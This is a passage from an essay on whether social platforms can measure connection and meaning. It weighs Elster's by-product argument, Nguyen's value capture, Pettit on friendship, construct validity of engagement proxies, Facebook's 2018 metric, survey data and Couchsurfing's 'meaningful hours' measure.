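Even here, people can want both the outside goal and the benefits of pursuing it. A Chartist could have hoped to win the vote and also noticed that the meetings did him good. Elster's objection applies to someone who has dropped the outside goal. So a reasonable version of the first premise is that connection and the sense of meaning require people to care about something besides the state itself, such as the other person or the task at hand.

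### Whose aim?

The second premise is about the company's aim, but the third is plausible only about the aims of the people who are supposed to become close. The argument needs to connect the company's aim to theirs.

Suppose a host gives regular dinners for shy people who are new to her town. At first she seats them at random, and when she asks a year later, one in twenty pairs who sat next to each other still meet. Then she starts seating them by shared interests, and the figure rises to one in eight. She was aiming at friendship, while her guests were talking about allotments. This is compatible with Rosa's claim that resonance cannot be produced on demand, because the host made friendships more common without being able to make any particular pair become friends.

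A ranking change can work the same way. Suppose engineers, with connection in mind, change a feed to rank news of a cousin's new baby above a celebrity's news. A woman who reads it and writes to her cousin is thinking about the baby, and the engineers' aim does not interfere with her message.

Elster argues that the benefits of taking part in politics, such as civic education, are essential by-products, and that people who take part mainly for those benefits will lose them. But he adds that the people who write a constitution may "secretly" have such benefits in mind. So designers can aim at a by-product in others, at least if they keep quiet about it.

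The gap also makes Facebook's 2018 metric weak evidence for the by-product argument. If the argument explained that metric's failure, there should be signs of people trying too hard to be close to others and failing. The leaked documents instead describe publishers and political parties chasing reach, and users posting full stops to push a post up the feed. Ordinary users also couldn't have been chasing the exact score, since the point values became public only with the leak. The argument may still be right about other designs.

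### Does it spoil things if people know?

Elster says that constitution-makers "cannot coherently invoke" such side effects in public. His reason is clearest for juries. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville admired American jury service more for what it taught jurors than for its effect on verdicts. Elster agrees that an observer could say this afterwards, but thinks jurors would spoil the lesson by seeing their own education as the main purpose of the trial. If he is right, a platform that wants to bring people together can either announce that aim, as Facebook did in January 2018, and undermine the effect, or keep it secret and manipulate its users.

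The political theorist Brian Barry, reviewing *Sour Grapes* in the London Review of Books, thought Elster had pressed the point too far. Jurors must take the verdict seriously to learn anything, but Barry saw no reason why they couldn't also believe that their education was the main reason for concentrating on the verdict. Elster also doubted that a person who travels to Calcutta in order to feel, and not only understand, a duty to humanity could be affected by the trip, because such a person would be too self-centred. Barry replied that the trip was a dramatic example of something ordinary, since people deliberately seek out or avoid upsetting experiences all the time. He accused Elster of blurring the difference between "mental gymnastics and psychological impossibility".

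Barry seems right about connection. A lonely widower can join a choir because his doctor told him it would help, remember that reason at every rehearsal, and still concentrate on the tenor part. Everyone at a speed-dating evening knows why the organiser arranged it. How much knowing the purpose gets in the way is an empirical question, and psychologists have run relevant experiments on pursuing happiness and on producing closeness.

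Knowledge does more damage when it concerns the other person's motives. If the host tells two guests that she put them together because she thought they would get on, they may be embarrassed for a minute. But if one guest learns a month later that the host paid the other to be friendly, she has reason to doubt that the other guest's interest in her was real. So a platform can probably be open about its general purpose without doing much harm, but anything that makes users doubt one another's motives is a greater risk.

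### Sleep, measured and unmeasured

Sleep is on Elster's list of by-products, and it is the clearest case for separating the parts of the argument. Frankl had patients whose fear of a bad night made them try so hard to sleep that they stayed awake. He told them to try to stay awake for as long as they could instead. A patient who follows this advice knows she is doing it in order to sleep, but for the moment she has stopped trying to sleep.

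A by-product can be as measurable as anything else. Sleep, for example, isn't hard to measure. A laboratory can attach electrodes to the scalp, beside the eyes and on the chin, and technicians can then score each 30-second stretch of the night as awake or in one of the stages of sleep. Connection is surely harder to measure than sleep, but the difficulty comes from what connection is like. Even if connection is a by-product, that doesn't make it any harder to measure.

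Other people can also improve someone's sleep on purpose. Suppose a hospital tells its ward managers to raise the average time patients sleep. The managers dim the corridor lights, oil a squeaking trolley and move the blood tests from five in the morning to seven. Average sleep rises from 5 hours 20 minutes to 6 hours 5 minutes. The managers aimed to increase sleep and had a measure of it as their target, but the patients did not have to try to sleep.

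A manager could still game this target by giving every patient sedatives, which would raise the recorded hours of sleep but leave patients groggy the next day. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and a better measure, perhaps one that included how alert patients were at noon, would reveal the problem.

Now suppose the hospital puts a screen beside each bed showing last night's sleep score, with a prize for the best sleeper on the ward. A woman wakes at three, looks at the screen and works out how many more minutes she needs. Even a perfectly accurate score would keep her awake. The by-product argument is right in this case, because the person who has to reach the state is now aiming at it.

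Something similar happens outside hospitals. Kelly Baron and colleagues (2017) coined the word "orthosomnia" for a preoccupation with perfecting sleep-tracker data, which they had seen in patients seeking treatment. Their evidence was a handful of case reports, which show that tracking can contribute to some people's sleep problems but not how often it does.

### When the platform's aim becomes the user's

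A defender of the argument can best reply by accepting the examples of the host and the ward managers but denying that platforms resemble them. A host does not show guests a score, whereas platforms show people how many friends they have and how many likes a photo got, and remind them to write to someone. The missing step would then be that a company that targets a measure of connection will push its users to pursue the same measure, as the messaging app did with its daily badge.

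Bucher (2015), in *Networking or What the Social Means in Social Media*, also supports the defender's case. On her account, being social on these sites simply means making connections within structures that the software sets up and keeps adjusting, and every click, share, like and post makes one. If so, a user who wants to be sociable can do little that the platform doesn't record. This goes too far if it leaves out what people write to one another, since a message of condolence and an insult are both posts. But Bucher is right that the site's design determines which gestures are easy to make.

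Prompts can do harm even when nobody chases a number. Suppose Ann has 100 contacts on a site, of whom 20 care about her and 80 are acquaintances. Here are some invented figures for her birthday, before and after the site starts sending reminders:

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings from people who care | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Greetings from acquaintances | 2 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
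| Total greetings | 12 | 60 |
| Share from people who care | 10/12 = 83% | 18/60 = 30% |

The count goes up fivefold, and Ann hears from eight more people who care about her, which is a real gain. But a greeting used to be good evidence that the sender cared, and now it is weak evidence. Ann gets such reminders herself, so she knows that a friend who had been thinking of her all week sends the same message as a man who tapped a button on the bus. Connection includes feeling cared for, so she has lost some of what the site was supposed to increase. Her position is like that of the patient in Stocker's hospital example, except that she has sixty greetings and cannot tell which came from people like Smith.

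Friendship is more fragile than sleep when a third party starts prompting people, because it depends on what each person believes about the other. A good night's rest is just as good if the patient later learns that a manager arranged it.

The reply is strong against visible counts and automatic reminders but weaker against measures that users never see. A company could ask a sample of people in confidence how close they feel to their friends and use the answers to choose between two rankings, without showing anyone a score. It can also remove scores it already shows, or let users hide them, as Instagram has done with like counts since 2021.

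People may discover what a measure rewards even when it is hidden from them. Suppose a ranking favours posts that start conversations, and a woman notices that her questions get far more replies from friends than her news does. She begins asking for restaurant tips she doesn't need. She has found a target by trial and error, and her friends are now answering questions she doesn't really mean. Facebook expected this sort of behaviour in 2018, when it said it would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

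The argument holds in principle only if such leaks are unavoidable and large enough to cancel whatever good the ranking does. Elster's account does not imply that they are. It does explain what goes wrong once users adopt the aim themselves. The danger is greater when they come to want the number for its own sake, which C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

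## The case that counting at scale loses what matters

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, makes an argument against metrics of connection and meaning that doesn't depend on Elster's claim about by-products. It would hold even if people could become close simply by trying. He set it out in two papers and then in *The Score*, a book for general readers published in January 2026. He makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is about information. An institution that wants to compare millions of people needs measures that strangers can collect and understand, and it gets them by leaving out context, which friendship and meaning depend on. The second is about motives. People start to aim at these thinner measures in place of what they used to care about.

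### A grade and a page of comments

In *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Nguyen explains that he gives every student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments can draw on hours of class discussion, and he fits them to the student, so a future journalist might get advice on her prose and a nursing student on how a theory applies to her work. Administrators like the grade because it leaves all this out. A dean who has met neither the teacher nor the student can understand a B and average it with other grades. The grading database also has a small box for notes, but nobody can average notes, so little of their content reaches senior staff.

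He takes much of this from Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification. A "hide" of land in England was once the amount that would support an average family, so a hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one on poor ground. An assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the river and what happened in a drought. Officials in a distant capital couldn't check such judgments, so centralised governments switched to acres. Anyone can measure land in acres, but the acreage doesn't show how many people the land will feed.

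Messages between friends are full of this kind of local knowledge. "You absolute donkey" is affectionate from a brother who has said it since he was six, and an insult from a stranger. To count the same thing for everyone, a platform will tend to count what a stranger could recognise, such as a heart or a five-word comment. Nguyen writes that this sort of data collection tends to filter out "the personal, the intimate, the special understanding". *The Score* makes the point about Twitter likes, which are the same whether a post made somebody chuckle or shook her to the core. A post that annoys her at first and changes her mind a week later may never get a like.

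Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, argues that better metrics would not solve the problem, because an institution needs its measures to be narrow, rigid and the same everywhere, and these qualities make them bad for a person to live by. Midbrow's *Philosopher Gets Ahead of the Game*, a review of the book, finds this convincing but grants that generalising has many valuable purposes. However, the argument is about metrics that people adopt as their own values. A company could still use a measure that nobody should live by, as a doctor uses a patient's temperature.

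### Rough measures and whole populations

All measurement discards detail, so the loss alone doesn't make a measure useless. Nguyen agrees, and in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the book, he explains when the loss matters. Large-scale data works best, he writes, for qualities that stay the same from one context to another, that people can count mechanically, and that involve no decision about values. Antibiotics suit this kind of data because they work in much the same way in most bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. Health suits it less well, because what counts as a healthy knee depends partly on what a person wants to do with it. An Olympic sprinter may accept pain at seventy for a medal at twenty-five, while someone else mainly wants to walk without pain for as long as possible.

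Connection seems to resemble health in that assessing it takes both knowledge of the particular case and a judgment about what matters. A phone call every Sunday may be a sign of closeness for one pair of brothers and of a quarrel for another pair who used to talk every day, and one has to know something about the brothers to tell which. Whether two friends who meet once a year and talk all night are closer than two who chat daily depends partly on what one values in a friend.

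However, Nguyen adds that rough approximations can help with large populations, as long as nobody treats them as decisive for individuals. Platforms apply metrics to both. A launch test compares two feeds across 100,000 users, while a ranking formula predicts whether a particular woman will care about her cousin's post. By Nguyen's standard, a measure of connection could be good enough for the test and too crude for the formula. Even so, a wrong prediction usually just means she glances at a dull post, so the predictions needn't be very accurate to be worth making.

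Questionnaires avoid part of the problem, because the person who answers supplies the context. A woman who rates how close she feels to her sister can think of their Sunday calls, an old loan and a bad Christmas before she picks a number. Her "four out of five" is more like a hide than an acre, because the assessor also used everything he knew about the valley before reporting a number of hides. It shares the hide's weakness too, since a reserved man's four may be an effusive man's five and the company can't check. But if the company assigns people to two feeds at random, each group will contain about as many reserved people, so the averages can still be compared. Validity tests can then show how well the answers track closeness, though an average won't show the company why people feel closer.

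Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that Nguyen uses the word "data" in a narrow sense. The trade-off holds for data aggregated from many people in many contexts, but anyone who studies one person in one context gets the nuance back. A widow who keeps a notebook of the friends she has rung is collecting data, and she knows that one call to Perth lasts two hours and covers three months of news. Nguyen could accept this, since he complains mainly about scale. His argument doesn't apply to a private notebook, but the notebook wouldn't help a company compare her with millions of other people.

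Nguyen thinks the trouble remains even when people choose the measure themselves. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, staff campaigning to protect the humanities vote for their own targets, and choose more posts and a more diverse faculty. He would have liked to include creative work, but nobody could track it over the years as representatives came and went. He uses the term "value swamping" for this loss of what a large group can't count.

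A platform can't avoid this loss by refusing to measure connection. Unless it shows posts chronologically, it still has to rank them by something, and clicks leave out more than a questionnaire does. Nguyen once complained to researchers who were building an AI to make "good art" and had used hours of Netflix engagement as the measure. They replied that they would use a better large dataset if he could show them one. Nguyen sees this as the core problem, because he doubts that such a dataset will ever exist. But the researchers' reply is also fair, because someone choosing between two flawed measures needs to know which loses less, not just that both lose something.

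### Two friendships with the same log

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to think that even an unsimplified record of behaviour would miss something about friendship. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), he argues that a friend must treat you well now and also be disposed to do so if circumstances were different, for example if it became less convenient. Someone who helps you only while it suits him gives you help but not friendship. Pettit doesn't require a friend's care to survive every possible circumstance.

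Suppose Joan and Lena each exchange 2,000 messages with a colleague over a year, Joan with Priya and Lena with Karen. The two sets of messages have the same wording and timing. When Priya's mother has an operation, Joan asks how it went, and Lena does the same when Karen's mother has one. Joan would keep writing if Priya left the firm. Lena writes because Karen decides who gets the good shifts, and she would stop within a week if Karen left. Neither Priya nor Karen leaves, so this difference never shows in the messages.

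The two pairs have identical logs, so any formula that uses only the logs must give them the same score. This is true however the formula weights a long comment, and even if it uses software that can read every word. Joan is a friend and Lena is not, so a score meant to measure friendship is wrong about at least one of the pairs.

This is a real limit, but it concerns what a log can establish about a particular pair. Logs can still be evidence about many pairs at once. Suppose a platform divides 1,000 pairs into busy and sparse logs, and past follow-up suggests that 70 per cent of busy pairs and 20 per cent of sparse pairs have friendships that would survive a change of job. It then tries a new feed that makes more pairs busy:

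| | Busy pairs | Sparse pairs | Friendships that would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 70% of 400 = 280 | 20% of 600 = 120 | 400 |
| New feed, same proportions | 70% of 500 = 350 | 20% of 500 = 100 | 450 |
| New feed, extra messages from reminders | 60% of 500 = 300 | 20% of 500 = 100 | 400 |

In the second row the platform has done some good, though it can't tell which pairs it helped. In the third, reminders have added people like Lena to the busy group, and the gain disappears even though the message counts are the same as in the second. So the platform would have to keep checking what a busy log correlates with. Goodhart's law is therefore a more serious worry here than Pettit's point.

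Circumstances also change on their own. People lose jobs, move house and fall ill, and a ten-year log will include some of those events. If Karen retires in March, the two logs will look very different by April. Facebook's experiment in boosting posts between friends and then stopping was a crude test of this kind. Other properties that depend on what would happen can be measured too. Engineers learn how strong a type of glass is by breaking samples, and then trust the panes they haven't broken. That method is harder to apply to friendships, because they vary more than panes of glass and few people would let a company try to break theirs.

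The simplest way to tell the two pairs apart is to ask Lena, who knows why she writes and might admit it in a confidential survey. Asking Karen would help less, because she feels as cared for as Priya does. If connection is only a feeling, Karen has as much of it as Priya, and Pettit's argument holds only if the care also has to be real. Karen can hear Lena's voice and see her face at lunch, but much like the platform, she has never seen what Lena would do if someone else decided the shifts.

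### When people adopt the number

Nguyen's claim about motives concerns what he calls value capture. By his definition, it happens when a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, her surroundings present her with an explicit and usually simplified version of them, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of life. He describes a relative's holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits and turned down the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. He also mentions people who join Twitter to connect with others and end up caring more about likes and followers.

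Someone captured by a metric may not notice. She can sincerely say she values her friends, but judge her birthday by the number of greetings she got. Nguyen doesn't count people as captured if they keep a measure under control. For example, someone might count steps for three months, ask whether her body feels better, and throw the tracker away if it doesn't.

Nguyen thinks numbers are attractive partly because they spare people hard choices between things they value, and partly because everyone understands them. It's easier to mention 10,000 followers over dinner than to explain why an old friendship matters. He likes scores in games, where the players can drop the goal when the game ends. *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, a favourable review by Rothfeld (2026), draws a similar contrast between scores in board games, which encourage invention, and scores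 in institutions, which tend to stifle people.

Nguyen thinks people can lose something by adopting a metric even when they consent to it. He was miserable when he climbed rocks to reach higher difficulty grades, and he became happy again when he looked for elegant climbs instead. He concludes that people do better when they can adjust their values according to how well their lives go when they live by them, which they can't do with a measure somebody else has fixed. Two old friends may find that they most enjoy walking for three hours and hardly talking. They would be unlikely to discover this if they had learnt to judge an afternoon by how much they said.

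Nguyen's best evidence comes from law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after the magazine US News & World Report began ranking them. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving a poor local community, because a lower rank cost them donations and applicants. Nguyen says the schools might have been responding to incentives while their values stayed the same. Prospective students seemed to have changed more deeply. Some cared about rank because employers did, but most seemed to care about the rank itself in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read. The paper gives Twitter as an example for social media but offers no comparable study of its users, so the claim has better support for rankings than for friendship.

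Martin (2026), who writes about board games, is less impressed by the book in his *Book Review* piece. He finds it repetitive and mainly objects that metrics aren't scoring systems, although people often treat them as such. A week's box-office takings, for example, are only a list until somebody decides to compete over them. If he is right, value capture comes from how people treat a number, and they can sometimes ignore it. But Martin also says he can't ignore his son's school grades, because colleges will consider them.

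Martin also disputes one of Nguyen's hopeful examples. Nguyen praises BoardGameGeek, a website that ranks games by users' ratings, and thinks its serious users pay little attention to the overall ranking. Martin strongly disagrees, citing the many notes he has received from users and the many publishers he has seen boast of their rank in advertisements. If Martin is right, the example is instead good evidence for Nguyen's general fear, since even people who play with scores for fun find a public ranking hard to ignore.

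### Scores that users never see

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, requires somebody to present the measure to the person. Users are shown their likes, follower counts and daily streaks, but not many of the metrics used for ranking. Facebook secretly gave a long comment 30 points, and hardly any user could have adopted that score as an idea of friendship. The claim that metrics lose information applies to hidden metrics too, because a hidden formula discards as much context as a published one.

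A hidden formula may still affect people through the numbers they can see, as with the woman who asked for restaurant tips because questions got replies. If she comes to care about the replies themselves, the visible reply count has changed what she values, and the company could remove that count without changing the ranking.

Publishers are a different case. BuzzFeed's staff felt pressed to make bad content, but they resented it, so they had not adopted the metric as their own value. They had an incentive problem, like the law schools. Facebook's staff are a better candidate for value capture. They could see the score, and Nguyen thinks groups can be captured too. He cites governments that worked to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index although there was no reward for doing so. But when Zuckerberg resisted a change that would have lowered the metric substantially, he may have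 been thinking of usage and revenue rather than the metric itself. It isn't clear from the leaked documents which it was.

A measure can also change people who never see it by changing what other people produce. Professional wine tasters usually score wine without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be overpowered by a peppery steak. Nguyen says winemakers have responded with big, fruity wines that score well on their own, and that drinkers who grow up with these may never learn how a wine can change with a meal. This can happen to drinkers who have never read a score. Similarly, if a feed ranks jokes and quarrels highly and people post accordingly, a teenager may come to think that this is what friends are like online. That isn't value capture by the strict definition, and it happens only if the people who post respond to the ranking.

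The essay in Issues in Science and Technology adds that hidden targets are easy to forget. It describes algorithms that predicted "student success", which administrators had defined by targets such as graduation rates rather than mental health or a rich social life. Someone who sees only the predictions may not realise that anybody chose what to count as success.

Nguyen defends some metrics, such as clear shared targets for cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where the gains from coordination are worth the loss of detail. In 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, he describes New York police figures that at first exposed corruption and bias, until officers learnt to improve them by discouraging people from reporting crimes. He admits that he got the story from *The Wire*, a television drama, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.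 He also says that everyone counts deaths in the same way, but that there is no shared way of counting mental health. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), a friendly profile, quotes him as saying that many philosophers are uncomfortable with trade-offs, which engineers deal with constantly.

He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale, some in small communities and some alone. He finds it hard to see what anyone would gain from a single specification of values in family organisation, for example, and he would presumably say the same of friendship. That is a good reason for a platform not to show its users a closeness score, but a weaker reason against using a confidential survey to choose between two feeds, because nobody has to guide their life by the result. The lost detail would matter if it led the company to pick the worse feed, and how often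 that happens depends on the measure.

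## The case that the proxies were crude

People who blame crude proxies think Facebook's metric went wrong mostly because its formula didn't distinguish a kind comment from an insult. They accept that connection is hard to measure, but so is pain, and doctors measure pain with questionnaires every day. They think Facebook used the formula to reorder the feed before anyone had established that high scores correlated with closeness, and that a proper check would have shown that insults were raising scores, so the company could have changed the formula.

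Engineers often repair measures like this. Alpert (2018), who worked at Facebook but not on its product metrics, writes that a team whose measurements miss some useful engineering work can start counting that work explicitly. She also imagines the people building Facebook in 2004 counting likes, comments and time spent, while knowing that these imperfectly indicate whether users get any value from the site. If she is right, a comment count is a reasonable first measure, but it is a mistake not to improve on it.

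### Testing a proxy before using it

Psychologists say that a measure has construct validity if it really captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Nobody can observe connection directly, so no single experiment can settle this, and researchers have to put together several kinds of evidence. Here is how a count of comments does as a proxy for connection on the usual checks for questionnaires, along with two more that Stray and colleagues list, face validity and content validity:

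| Test | What it asks | Result for comment counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does repeating the measurement give the same answer? | Passes, because two computers counting the same comments will agree |
| Face validity | Is the measure plausible? | Passes, because friends do comment on each other's posts |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant part of the construct? | Fails, because it leaves out visits, phone calls and whether anyone felt cared for |
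| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other accepted measures? | Partly passes, because Facebook's study with Robert Kraut linked comments and messages to less loneliness, especially between close friends |
| Discriminant validity | Does it capture something that measures of other things miss? | Fails, because a quarrel raises it as much as a reunion does |

The convergent result and Facebook's pre-launch survey both suggest counting only comments between friends. People in the survey cared more about who responded to them than about how. If the formula had multiplied strangers' interactions by 0 instead of 0.3, the political jibe in the earlier example would have scored 0 instead of 393, and the dog photo would have kept its 240. But the formula would still have counted quarrels between friends, and it would have excluded comments between parents who were still strangers in a group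 for premature babies.

Facebook later had some direct evidence that its proxy was weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked document on the switch to the new metric, which covers large samples of users. The switch had at best barely significant effects on whether users thought the feed showed them people who were important to them, on the feed's relevance, and on satisfaction with it. In a separate test in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. So the metric slowed the fall in comments but did little to show people the friends they cared about, as one would expect if comments were a poor proxy. This evidence is limited because seeing important people in a feed isn't the same as feeling close to them. Facebook's staff also found such survey measures too noisy for everyday decisions, so the surveys could have missed a small improvement.

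### From a value to a metric

Operationalising a value means deciding what it will mean in a particular system. Stray and colleagues work through a seven-step example in which a news service wants to expose readers to more political perspectives. They say it illustrates typical practice, based on their experience with large recommenders.

First, the team studies what could go wrong, since people sometimes react to opposing views by rejecting them. Second, it develops a metric by asking human raters a question, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and training a model to predict their ratings. Third, it compares designs, such as a new ranking and a box of related articles under each story. Fourth, it builds the design it prefers. Fifth, it tests the change on old data and then on small groups of users, and argues for it inside the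 company if other measures fall. Sixth, it sets limits that stop later changes from undoing the gain. Finally, it keeps checking whether the metric still tracks the value, using surveys and interviews as well as logs.

A team that tried this for connection would have trouble at the second step. Stray and colleagues suggest using existing questionnaires as indicators, with statements such as "I have friends with whom I can share my joys and sorrows". Like the questions about meaning, these concern a person's whole life, not a single post. The topic of a post helps little, because a post about football could be an invitation to watch the match together or a list of injured players. Stray and colleagues consider predicting how a particular user will relate to a post an open problem.

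The company could get round this by using two measures. Raters could mark posts whose writers seem to need their friends, such as news of a death in the family, and a model could learn to find similar posts and show them to those friends. Some months later, the company would use the questionnaire to check whether people with the new feed felt better supported than people without it.

The weights don't have to be guesses either. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2020) started from Twitter's "see less often" control. People rarely use it, but someone who does has clearly not enjoyed the post. The researchers used it as a reference point to infer how well likes, shares and other actions indicate whether users valued a post. A company could use answers to a question about closeness in the same way, instead of hurriedly assigning 30 points to a comment.

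Facebook took some of these steps but rushed setting the weights. Its researchers noticed the trouble with angry comments within a year, but the company didn't make some of the main fixes until 2020. Poor measurement can't explain that delay.

### Asking people where they felt connected

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California repeatedly surveys a national panel of American adults and asks them directly about connection. The first wave ran from March to May 2023, and the Neely Center's *Social Media Index* gives a sample size of 1,965. Respondents say which services they use and whether they have "experienced a meaningful connection with others" on each. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* gives the full wording of the question, which covers the past four weeks and lists exchanging emotional support and bonding over shared experiences as examples.

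In 2023, 47.5 per cent of people who used text messaging reported such a connection there, as did 45.4 per cent of FaceTime users, but only 8.7 per cent of YouTube users and 4.1 per cent of users of Pinterest, a site for collecting pictures and ideas. In the same survey, YouTube had the highest share of users who reported learning something useful or important, at 47.9 per cent, followed by Pinterest at 34.7 per cent.

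These differences are good evidence that the question measures connection. Such a measure should be higher where people talk to friends and family than where they watch videos by strangers, and this one is, by a wide margin. The order reverses for learning, which suggests that people are not just giving high marks to services they like, so the question has some discriminant validity.

The survey results are much weaker evidence of what the services cause. People mostly text those they already know, so persuading a lonely YouTube viewer to text more would not give him anyone to text. Respondents also reported whether they had a meaningful connection at least once in four weeks, which favours services that people use often. If, for illustration, every use of any service had a 1 in 200 chance of producing a meaningful connection, someone who had 128 text conversations in four weeks would have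 a 47 per cent chance of at least one, and someone who opened YouTube 18 times would have a 9 per cent chance. That would reproduce the gap in the survey even though a text and a video were equally likely to produce a connection.

But frequency can't be the full explanation. In the same wave, 82 per cent of adults used email several times a day and 80 per cent texted that often, yet email ranked below both texting and FaceTime for connection.

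Motyl reports that in the wave from October 2024 to January 2025, most users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging reported a meaningful connection. Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, X and YouTube tied for last. Since 2023 the rate had risen by 11.6 points for WhatsApp, 6.7 for FaceTime, 6.2 for Snapchat, and 4.5 each for text messaging and Instagram. The other 11 services showed no significant change. Motyl had suspected that holidays caused an earlier rise, but the rates stayed high through May 2024. Without an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from changes in the apps rather than in people's lives.

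A company choosing between two versions of a feed has to use the question to detect a small difference within one service. Suppose the better version would raise YouTube's figure from 8.7 to 9.2 per cent. By the standard calculation, the company would need about 50,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 metric, so the largest companies could survey that many, but a smaller one would struggle.

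### Surveys about single posts

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they already used surveys about individual posts. Even with mediocre questions, such surveys have an advantage over comment counts because they usually go to a random sample, and a publisher can't choose who gets one or send supporters to fill it in. A small minority of users often accounts for most of the activity on a platform, so a comment count mainly reflects that minority's habits.

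Testing can fix many of the problems that participants reported. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would anger other people. They also tend to give fours and fives on five-point scales, so YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three kinds of praise in between. Models that predict the answers do better on some subjects than on others (the workshop's example was cats and politics), and a company can collect more answers where its models are weak.

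Two results from leaked Facebook documents suggest that such repairs can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether people would call a political post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Later it added a model of what people dislike, based partly on clicks on the cross that hides a post. The worth-your-time measure rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 per cent less common. The results support the view that the choice of proxy matters, but neither test measured connection.

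### What a weak signal can do

One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which sounds almost useless. To illustrate what it would mean with invented numbers, say a viewer has 10,000 candidate posts. If she rated them all out of 100, the average would be 50 and the standard deviation 12. The system chooses the 100 posts with the highest predicted ratings, which are the top 1 per cent.

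If the ratings and the predictions both follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent of predictions lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings of those posts exceed the average by that amount multiplied by the correlation:

expected gain = correlation × 2.67 × 12

With a correlation of 0.2 the gain is 6.4 points. The same assumptions give the rest of this table:

| How the system chooses 100 posts | Average rating | Posts she would rate above 50 | Posts from her true top 100 |
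|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Prediction with correlation 0.2 | 56 | 71 | 3 |
| Prediction with correlation 0.5 | 66 | 94 | 13 |
| Perfect prediction | 82 | 100 | 100 |

So selecting posts with the weak signal turns up almost none of her favourites, and 29 of the selected posts are worse than average. Her feed is still noticeably better than chance would make it, with a fifth of the improvement that perfect prediction would bring. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would add another ten points, which is a strong practical reason to work on the proxy. The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.2, because people's answers are inconsistent. If half the variation in the answers were noise from mood or haste, the correlation with her settled opinion would be about 0.28.

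The example is weak because it assumes that the signal works as well at the top of the list as in the middle, even though publishers study what gets to the top. Suppose 30 of the 100 chosen posts are bait that the model scores too highly, and she would rate them at 35. The other 70 still average 56.4, but the overall average is 0.7 × 56.4 + 0.3 × 35 = 50, so the system does no better than chance.

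### Correlation without a theory

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the Cambridge philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova and her co-author Daniel Haybron accept the basic logic of validating a measure by weighing many kinds of evidence about the construct. But they argue that well-being researchers rely in practice on correlations between questionnaires and neglect theories of what well-being is. A questionnaire can therefore pass the usual statistical tests and still measure the wrong thing.

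The same could happen with connection. Suppose a researcher drafts ten statements about a friend. Nine concern warmth, and the tenth is "She would tell me if I were making a mistake". Answers to the tenth hardly correlate with the others, so the researcher drops it, and the scale becomes more consistent. The scale now measures warmth well, but the researcher has answered a question about friendship without noticing, by treating candour as if it were not part of closeness.

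This criticism applies even more strongly to platforms. Several at the workshop had experimented with survey wording to find questions that correlated with their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. That question may be very useful for demoting false posts, but the correlation doesn't show that it measures what users think is good for the world.

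Alexandrova's objection is compatible with blaming crude proxies, because she does not argue that well-being is impossible to measure. But it does make the proxies harder to fix, since a company would have to say what it thinks connection is and defend that view before its statisticians could tell whether a survey works.

### Couchsurfing's hours together

Couchsurfing is a website where travellers find people who will put them up for free. According to a transcript of a talk by Tristan Harris on Digitalcast, its designers wanted to match guests with hosts and also to create "lasting, positive experiences and relationships" between people who had never met, and in 2007 they introduced a way to measure this. Joe Edelman developed the site's "meaning-based" metrics, according to RadicalxChange's speaker biography, *Joe Edelman*.

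In *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, Harris describes how Couchsurfing measured the hours two people spent together and whether those hours were good, then subtracted the time they had spent on the website. It called the result "orchestrated conviviality". If a guest and a host each spent two hours on the site and then enjoyed nine hours together, the result would be 18 good hours minus 4, or 14. If a clumsy search page had kept each of them on the site for five hours, the result would be 8. Designers could therefore raise the score by getting people off the site sooner, which would lower a score based on viewing time.

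This measure has much better content validity than counting comments, because it includes what happens offline and asks people whether it was any good. But guests may feel obliged to be kind about a host who gave them a free bed. Harris also describes the total as hours that would never have existed without Couchsurfing, but the subtraction can't establish that, since a guest might have had an equally good evening at a hostel. Harris was campaigning for this kind of design, and his account is an anecdote about a good idea. Testing whether the measure held up would require Couchsurfing's own figures over several years and a check on whether guests and hosts stayed in touch.

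Couchsurfing still describes its purpose in similar terms. It rebuilt its whole platform in May 2026 and says that one question guided every decision: "will this actually bring people together?"

### Would a better proxy last?

The obvious objection is that a better proxy only works until people learn to game it. Once Facebook stopped giving points for a comment that was just a full stop, anyone who wanted to push a post up the feed could type a few words instead. If every fix leads people to find a new way to game the metric, a company's measure of connection may always be out of date.

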